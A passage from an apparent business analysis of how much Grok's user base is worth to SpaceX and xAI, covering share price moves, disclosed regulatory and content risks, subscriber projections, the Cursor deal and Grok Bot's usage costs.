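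SpaceX sold the shares at $135 each. They peaked at $211 within days but closed at $125.33 on 4 August, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) linked the decline to investors' worries about heavy spending and slow returns at technology companies. We can't infer what investors thought of Grok from the share price, because it also reflects rockets, Starlink and the rented data centers.

### The risks that SpaceX disclosed

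SpaceX warned investors that features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode increase the risk of explicit content and non-consensual images, and could lead to lawsuits, penalties, or a backlash from users and advertisers. It also disclosed that regulators were investigating and that it had already lost access to some markets.

Apple or Google could remove Grok's app if it broke their rules, and xAI would then lose a way of selling subscriptions.

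These warnings matter for the value of Grok's audience because sexual content accounts for much of its heaviest use. A subscriber count doesn't distinguish people who subscribe for the Spicy mode from people who subscribe to write software. Both pay the same, but xAI may lose the first group if a regulator or an app store forces it to remove the mode.

SpaceX also admitted that it had few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors, and that its AI business might never become profitable.

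### The case for a higher value

Optimists can reasonably argue that last year's revenue is a poor guide to what Grok's users will be worth. Grok's paying subscribers doubled in the first three months of 2026, and nearly all of its users had not bought a plan. If 13% of its 117 million users paid, as Sunil reported for Claude, Grok would have 15 million subscribers. They would pay about $3.5 billion a year at $19 a month, or $7.7 billion at $42, which is more than the segment's loss in 2025.

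That is an ambitious target, because the 117 million includes occasional users inside X, who are less likely to pay. Serving 15 million subscribers would also cost far more than serving 1.9 million.

X gives xAI a cheap way to promote Grok, and Grok can also make X more valuable. SpaceX uses Grok to help advertisers design campaigns and plans to build it further into X's search and recommendations. Any extra advertising revenue would appear under X, so Grok's subscription revenue would understate its contribution.

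The third argument concerns data. Posts on X give Grok recent information, and SpaceX expects Cursor to supply records of how programmers work, which it can use to train better models. Outsiders can't easily check the value of this data, because neither the financial accounts nor the user counts show how much it improves Grok. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Cursor's developer, which suggests that it didn't consider Grok's own audience a sufficient source of data.

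Morningstar argues that if Grok were xAI's real advantage over competitors, Anthropic would be the last company to rent xAI's servers. This is persuasive about where xAI's money comes from in 2026, but it doesn't prove that Grok has no value. xAI could be renting out spare capacity while it builds the product, and could take the processors back later.

The cost of waiting is a more serious objection. Peers noted in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX as a whole used up $16 billion of cash in the second quarter on $7.8 billion of revenue. Waiting at that cost makes sense only if Grok's audience grows or starts paying much more, but Grok was losing US app users in the same quarter.

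### Grok Bot and the cost of heavy use

Grok Bot, the paid agent that xAI launched in August, is the best evidence so far that people will pay for a Grok product. It can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices for customers. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, and that businesses were the fastest-growing group.

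The 800,000 can't be added to the 1.9 million Grok subscribers or compared directly with them. The 800,000 are people who used a paid product in a given week, the 1.9 million are paid plans from six months earlier, and some people may be in both groups. Grok Bot's growth also doesn't mean the Grok chatbot has regained its rank, because they are separate products.

On 1 November, Musk told a customer on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", Osmonbekov reported. The customer had used up an allowance four days early and wanted it reset. Fortune's headline put the remark in the present tense, but Musk wrote "was", so he may have been explaining why xAI had tightened its limits. He gave no figures for cost or revenue.

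Heavier use can make the problem worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer pays $30 a month and each task costs xAI 50 cents in computing power. A customer who orders 40 tasks a month costs xAI $20, leaving it $10, but one who orders 100 costs $50, so xAI loses $20. Musk told analysts that customers were using Grok Bot more each week, which helps in a ranking by usage but hurts profits if the price stays the same.

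Ordinary chatbots have a milder form of the same problem. Frequent users raise Grok's rank by visits or daily users, but under a flat subscription they bring in no more money than occasional users and cost more to serve. A free user who makes hundreds of images also helps Grok's ranking but pays nothing.

xAI must also decide whether to use its processors for Grok or for tenants. Musk said the aim was to divide them equally, though he thought Grok Bot might eventually use most of them. To bring in as much as Anthropic had agreed to pay, Grok Bot's 800,000 users would each have to spend about $1,560 a month. Some businesses might pay that much for an agent that replaced hours of work, but they would be buying a very different product from the chatbot that ranked third in January.
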